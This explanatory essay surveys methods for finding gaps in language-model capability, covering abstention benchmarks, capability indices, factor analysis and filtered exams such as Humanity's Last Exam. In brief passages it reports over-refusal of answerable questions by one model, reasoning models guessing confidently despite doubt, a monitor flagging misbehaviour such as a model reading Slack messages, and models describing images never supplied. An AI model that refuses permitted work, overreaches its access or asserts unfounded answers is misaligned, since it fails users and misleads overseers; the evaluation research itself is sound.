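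For each model, the researchers used the 18 ratings and the unguessability figure to train a statistical predictor of whether the model would answer a particular question. They compared it with a predictor based on a standard numerical summary of the question's words, and with a language model they had trained on the text of the questions.

The results in the table are averages across the 15 models. Each figure is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

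| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings were most useful on unfamiliar material, where a buyer would most want a prediction. But 0.75 still means the predictor ranks one in four pairs of questions in the wrong order. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the figure on new benchmarks was only 0.71.

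The ability estimates are also less certain for strong models. Few of the questions are at level 5, and the best models still answered many of those correctly. The researchers added an artificial point with no successes at level 20 to make the curve come down, and this point carries half the weight in the fit. An estimated ability above 5 therefore depends partly on an assumption. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, but models have improved a great deal since o1, so the scales need harder questions.

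For the lorry test, ratings could help check whether the two halves of a pair match. If the incomplete tasks had higher ratings for verbal comprehension, for instance, a model might fail them because they were harder to read. Some differences are unavoidable, since the incomplete tasks require no multiplication.

### How AbstentionBench compares

AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. Some of these questions lack necessary information, and some rest on a false premise. Others are about things that are unknown, are a matter of personal opinion, or have changed since the model was trained. The datasets also contain answerable questions. GSM8K-Abstain, the part closest to the lorry test, keeps the original school maths problems and adds a version of each without its context.

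| | Lorry test | GSM8K-Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the incomplete version | One fact replaced | Everything before the final question removed |
| Length | About the same | Much shorter |
| Main score | Share of pairs with both halves right | Share of unanswerable questions declined |
| Response that passes | Names the missing fact | Any suitable expression of uncertainty |

Removing the whole context makes the problem much easier to notice, and a model could do well by declining very short questions. A model that declined everything would get 100% on the main score. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of a model's refusals that were appropriate, and combined the two in an F1 score:

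F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that declined everything would have 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 67%, while one that answered everything would have an F1 of zero. Both models would score zero if a pair counted only when the model answered the answerable question and declined the unanswerable one. This made little difference to the 2025 results, because most models rarely declined answerable questions.

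The benchmark's best-known finding is that training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science, the usual focus of such training. The reasoning models often gave a definite answer even when their working included expressions of doubt.

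The researchers suggest that the cause is training that rewards only correct answers. If a correct answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. "I don't know" always scores 0, so this training favors guessing over declining to answer.

The comparison covers only two pairs of models, and the harness made them stop reasoning after 4,000 tokens and begin their final answer, which might have pushed them towards definite answers. But when the researchers varied the limit for one of the models, more reasoning improved its accuracy without improving its abstention, and made abstention worse on one dataset. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

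Results for newer models are scattered. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*, an automatically compiled table, lists figures from May 2026 for the benchmark's unanswerable mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 declined 67.9% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 each declined 62.3%. None of the three declined an answerable problem. The percentages match a sample of 53 unanswerable and 47 answerable problems. If that was the sample, GPT-5.2 declined only three more problems than each of the others, and each model's margin of error is about 13 points.

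Some later models have the opposite weakness and decline questions that can be answered. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about changes in satellite images, including 12 that the available evidence can't answer. It ran each question three times, and ten models declined in at least 30 of the 36 runs on those 12. But GPT-6 Astra also declined in 38.8% of runs on one group of answerable questions, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. Testing only the unanswerable questions would not have revealed this weakness.

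Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench* provides code for running the whole benchmark on other models, but nobody seems to have published full results for the leading models of autumn 2026.

### What can still go wrong

The lorry tasks are artificial. Real users leave out facts in messier ways, and often expect the model to find the missing fact in a file, look it up or use a sensible default, so a model that passes may still invent a missing deadline in a long email exchange. A tester could collect real requests where the user later had to supply a missing fact, and pair each original request with its completed version. That would take longer, and the two versions would probably also differ in other ways.

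Unintended differences between complete and incomplete tasks are hard to see by reading them. A better check is to train a simple classifier to tell the two apart by their length, numbers or individual words, then test it on new pairs. Gururangan and colleagues ran a similar check on the SNLI dataset. The classifier would detect the difference in length in GSM8K-Abstain, but it might miss subtler clues that a large language model can use.

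A successful test may also become a training target. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* used QuestBench and AbstentionBench to both train and test models. Training a model to notice missing facts is worthwhile, but a higher score on questions from the same datasets could mean that the model has learned their style. Kirichenko and colleagues report a similar problem with one of AbstentionBench's sources. Developers had trained two families of models on its training questions, so those models had practised on questions like those in the test.

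Keeping the pairs secret helps, as does writing new ones for each model. Changing the kind of gap is even better. If developers have trained a model on arithmetic problems with missing weights and prices, the tester could ask it to book a meeting without giving a date, or to edit a file that doesn't exist. A model that has learned only to check arithmetic problems for missing numbers would probably fail.

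Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model gets something wrong but can't confirm that it has fully learned the task, because nobody can write every variation. The same applies to the lorry test. A score of 10% shows that a model doesn't reliably detect missing facts in simple problems, at least with the prompt and settings used, but a score of 95% shows only that it detects most of the gaps the tester thought of.

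## How can gaps be found that nobody thought to test?

The lorry test checks for a gap that somebody had already thought of. To find one that nobody has thought of, a tester has to look for surprising results. The easiest place to start is with existing scores, because benchmarks agree enough for an unusual result to stand out.

### What one number can predict

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares 17 benchmarks and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

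The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) builds on this agreement. It combines 39 benchmarks into one number, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. If C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and k how steeply scores rise with capability, the expected score is

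1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Zhou and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to each of their 18 demand scales.

A program finds the values of C, D and k that best fit all the available scores. The models don't all need scores on the same tests. A 2023 model may get almost nothing right on today's benchmarks, and a current model almost everything right on the old ones, but the scores of models released in between link the two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a reader's notes on the paper, chrisg777 reports that the combined scale predicted METR's time horizons better than single benchmarks typically did.

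Some of the agreement between benchmarks only reflects progress over time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Suppose five models from 2023 and five from 2026 take two benchmarks, and every newer model beats every older one on both. Even if the two benchmarks' rankings are unrelated within each group of five, the rank correlation across all ten models will average about 0.76. A figure of 0.73 is therefore weak evidence that benchmarks rank current models similarly.

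The size of a step on the index also has no fixed meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the intervals. A ten-point rise near the bottom of the scale may not be the same improvement as one near the top.

### Rankings that hold up when scores do not

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring them. His evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, as on ImageNet. ImageNet rankings also hold on many other datasets.

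The hardest check was ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from noisy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything except size. They trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy didn't carry over, even between similar datasets.

Hardt doesn't claim the same stability for language models. Developers now train on huge and often undisclosed collections of text, so one model may have had far more practice than another on tasks like those in the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tried to remove this advantage by giving 61 open models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it.

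They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ. Two rankings without ties put a share of (1 + τ) ÷ 2 of the model pairs in the same order. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so this share rose from 76% to 88%. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also brought the rankings on these two benchmarks closer together, using a method that needs no training data.

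The models in the study had at most 14 billion parameters, and outsiders often can't retrain leading commercial models this way. The new rankings also reflect what a model could do after training, whereas most people use a model as it comes. But the comparison can help explain a weak result. If brief training removes the weakness, the model probably lacked practice with that kind of task. If the weakness remains, a lack of practice alone is unlikely to explain it.

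Hardt notes that when a benchmark combines many tests into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the leaders. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's places on five tests. Model B beats model A on three of them, so B leads with an average place of 1.4 to A's 1.6. Then model C joins and finishes between A and B on the two tests that A wins, and last on the other three. B's average place worsens to 1.8 while A's stays at 1.6, so A now leads, although neither model's answers have changed.

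Wording can also affect rankings. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for a theory of capability, tested seven small open models on eight benchmarks with reworded questions. Performance varied by 10 to 50 percentage points across natural phrasings, and the researchers warn that differences this large can change the models' ranking. Hardt considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

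### Looking for departures from the index

A general index predicts scores well but is poor for finding gaps, because a gap is a result the index doesn't predict. The table gives an invented example of a model with an index of 150, where k is 0.1 for every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Expected score | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 135 | 82% | 84% | +2 |
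| Long documents | 137 | 79% | 78% | −1 |
| Programming | 140 | 73% | 77% | +4 |
| Science questions | 142 | 69% | 66% | −3 |
| Reading clock faces | 143 | 67% | 31% | −36 |

The trouble with clocks is obvious in the last column but not visible in the index of 150. If the index were a plain average of 39 benchmarks, a 36-point shortfall on one of them would lower it by only 0.9 points, which is the dilution problem again. A tester still has to know how far predictions usually miss. If the typical miss is 8 points, a difference of −36 is well worth investigating, while +4 and −3 are too small to matter.

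Real departures also form patterns. After removing the dominant general dimension from its data, Epoch AI found a second one, which it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. chrisg777 loosely describes it as being good at code and bad at everything else. Two models with the same index score could therefore have quite different strengths.

The method can't detect a weakness that all models share. If every model at this level scored about 31% on clock faces, the program would fit a difficulty of 158 instead of 143. The expected score would then be 31%, so no gap would appear. The index would rate clock reading as a hard task, even though children learn it at school. Finding this kind of gap requires comparing models with something other than models.

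### Models with several abilities

A statistical model can also estimate several abilities from the same results. Kearns did this with 4,395 language models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and following objects as people swap them. His method, factor analysis, looks for groups of tasks on which the same models do well, and explains each group by an unobserved ability. In simplified form,

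score = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₅F₅ + error

Each F is a model's level on one of five abilities, and each w is how much the task depends on that ability.

With the ordinary version of this method, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks share, and larger models scored higher on it. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, so he made size a separate influence on the abilities. He also converted the scores to a scale that accounts for guessing and for scores flattening near the top.

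Three main abilities then emerged, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first mattered most for simple counting and reading formulas, the second for sarcasm and common-sense judgements, and the third for keeping track of changes over several steps. A single index can't show which of these abilities a model is weak in. If it is weak in the third, a tester can expect trouble with other tasks that involve tracking changes, including ones nobody has tried yet.

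Kearns's own results suggest that converting the scores was the main reason the dominant factor disappeared, although he credits including size. When he converted the scores but left out the separate term for size, he found almost the same three abilities, at 41%, 37% and 14%.

Kearns tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time and estimating each model's abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the left-out task to learn how it depended on those abilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an established method. His method did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the difference in the averages comes from a single task, which involves working out when a person could have done something.

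The failed predictions may be more useful for finding gaps than the successful ones. Errors were largest on that task and on one about deciding who is lying. Good results on other tasks were little help in predicting how the best models would do on these two, so tasks like them need their own tests.

The approach has other limits. All the tasks are artificial multiple-choice puzzles, and none concerns safety. Estimating more abilities doesn't always help. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) tried this when tracking models during training, and it worked worse than using a separate single-ability model for each benchmark. Factor analysis can't discover an ability that none of the tasks requires.

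### Starting from a theory

Kearns starts with the scores and works towards abilities. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for starting with a theory. A nomological network (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how abilities should relate to each other and to observable tasks. A word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from this network, so researchers need the network before they can judge whether a test measures reasoning.

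Freiesleben proposes four steps:

1. Draw the network. For example, reasoning should rise with working memory (holding information in mind while using it) but be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task that makes up reasoning, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and check that it agrees with other tests of that task.
3. Combine the tasks into a reasoning score and see whether it correlates with other abilities as the network predicts.
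4. If it doesn't, revise the benchmarks or the network.

A network can reveal gaps by showing which abilities have no test and which combinations of scores are suspicious. If a model scores very high on reasoning but very low on working memory, either one of the tests is faulty or the two abilities are less closely linked in models than in people. We can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmarks first, because machine learning has weaker traditions of checking tests than psychology does.

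He suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted map of human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which he cites, turned this theory into a checklist of ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-5 scored just under 60% overall but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Ordinary benchmarks rarely expose this weakness because they put everything the model needs into a single session. Even on the checklist, a complete lack of long-term memory storage lowers the total by only ten points, so the separate scores are more useful than the total.

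Products can store notes and feed them back to the model later, so the zero may also depend on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 did.

Kearns thinks it is misguided to apply whole systems of human abilities to language models, because models improve predictably as developers add parameters, and human abilities don't develop that way. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, argue that human tests work because they were designed for people. A student who passes the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, but we can't infer the same about a model that passes. Freiesleben accepts that the network of abilities for models may end up looking different from the human one, but he prefers to start with the human one because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway.

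These objections weaken the checklist's total as a measure of general intelligence more than they weaken the checklist as a guide to where to look for gaps. But models can also fail in ways that a checklist of human abilities wouldn't cover. The models in the Mirage study often described images that nobody had given them, and psychologists don't normally need to test whether a person notices that an X-ray is missing.

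### Having models write the tests

A model can propose and run far more tests than people could write by hand. In *AutoBencher* (2024), Li, Kaiyom and colleagues had a language model suggest topics and write questions using reference material such as Wikipedia articles. The program gave the questions to other models and used their results to choose the next topics. It looked for difficult topics and for results that existing benchmarks wouldn't predict, as with the clock faces in the table. Its question sets produced 22% more errors than existing benchmarks. One gap it found was Gemini Pro's poor knowledge of the Permian extinction, a mass extinction about 250 million years ago.

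A large search will also find gaps that don't exist. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 200 topics, and the program asks 50 questions about each. The lowest topic score will be about 64% by chance alone. To check a suspected gap, the tester should write new questions on the same topic and use only those to estimate the model's accuracy.

The search is also limited to tests that the question-writing model can generate and grade. A text-only model won't produce a useful test of reading clock faces, and two models trained on similar data may miss the same gaps. People can widen the search by supplying topics from the checklist or from failures users have reported.

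### Records of real use

Users try things that neither a tester nor a model would propose. When OpenAI replayed its employees' past programming tasks with Astra, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour about once in 1,600 tasks. Few testers would have thought to write the task about duplicate notifications, in which Astra read Slack messages.

A small random sample would probably miss failures this rare. Testers need either many records or a way to pick out suspicious ones, such as complaints, abandoned conversations and work that somebody later had to redo.

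Records may contain little evidence of a serious gap, because people stop asking for things that a model does badly and don't complain about mistakes they haven't noticed. A tester can partly correct for this by asking users which tasks they have stopped giving the model, and by having experts check a random sample of apparently successful work.

Records also show how often each kind of task comes up, and this can determine which model is better. Suppose one model gets 90% on programming and 60% on writing, while another gets 75% on both. If 70% of a company's tasks are programming and the rest are writing, the first model scores 81% overall and the second scores 75%. If 70% are writing, the first model's score falls to 69%, below the second's. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found the same effect with real benchmarks. It repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, one of which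 followed the mix of subjects on Chatbot Arena. Changing the mix altered some models' ranks and sometimes changed the top model.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Another way to look for gaps is to collect only questions that current models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam did this with the help of nearly 1,000 experts. It tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly, Riemer and Peter report. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%.

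These scores showed that experts could write many questions that the models of the time failed. They didn't show what share of all expert questions the models would fail, because the exam's makers had removed the ones that models could answer. An exam about cooking made the same way could also have started with scores near zero.

The filter can make a new model look like a breakthrough when it is no better than the old one. Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of a large pool of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the exam keeps only the questions that A missed, A scores zero and B scores about 60%. Real models share many mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it still makes early comparisons unreliable. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* also cautions that small differences between such low scores don't meaningfully separate the models.

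Selecting questions that models fail also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 with wrong answer keys, and models can answer 80% of the others. The filter leaves 190 sound questions but keeps nearly all the faulty ones, since a correct answer doesn't match a wrong key. Faulty questions then make up about 21% of the exam instead of 5%. Expert review can remove some of them, but the filter may help explain why FutureHouse found so many contradicted answers in the exam's chemistry and biology questions.

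By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3%, ahead of GPT-5 at 25.3%. Riemer and Peter attribute the rise to models getting better at the kinds of questions the exam contains. Real progress in those subjects would also raise scores, and so would the filter's bias towards the older models' specific mistakes. The total score isn't enough to tell these causes apart. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, now lists the original exam as a legacy evaluation on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index.

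BIG-Bench Hard, the source of Kearns' data, similarly includes only tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. Such collections help track progress on known weaknesses. To learn how common a weakness is, a tester should choose the topics first, write the questions without trying them on a model, and keep the ones that models get right. Makers of filtered exams could provide much of the same information by publishing the number of questions they rejected at each stage and a sample of those questions.
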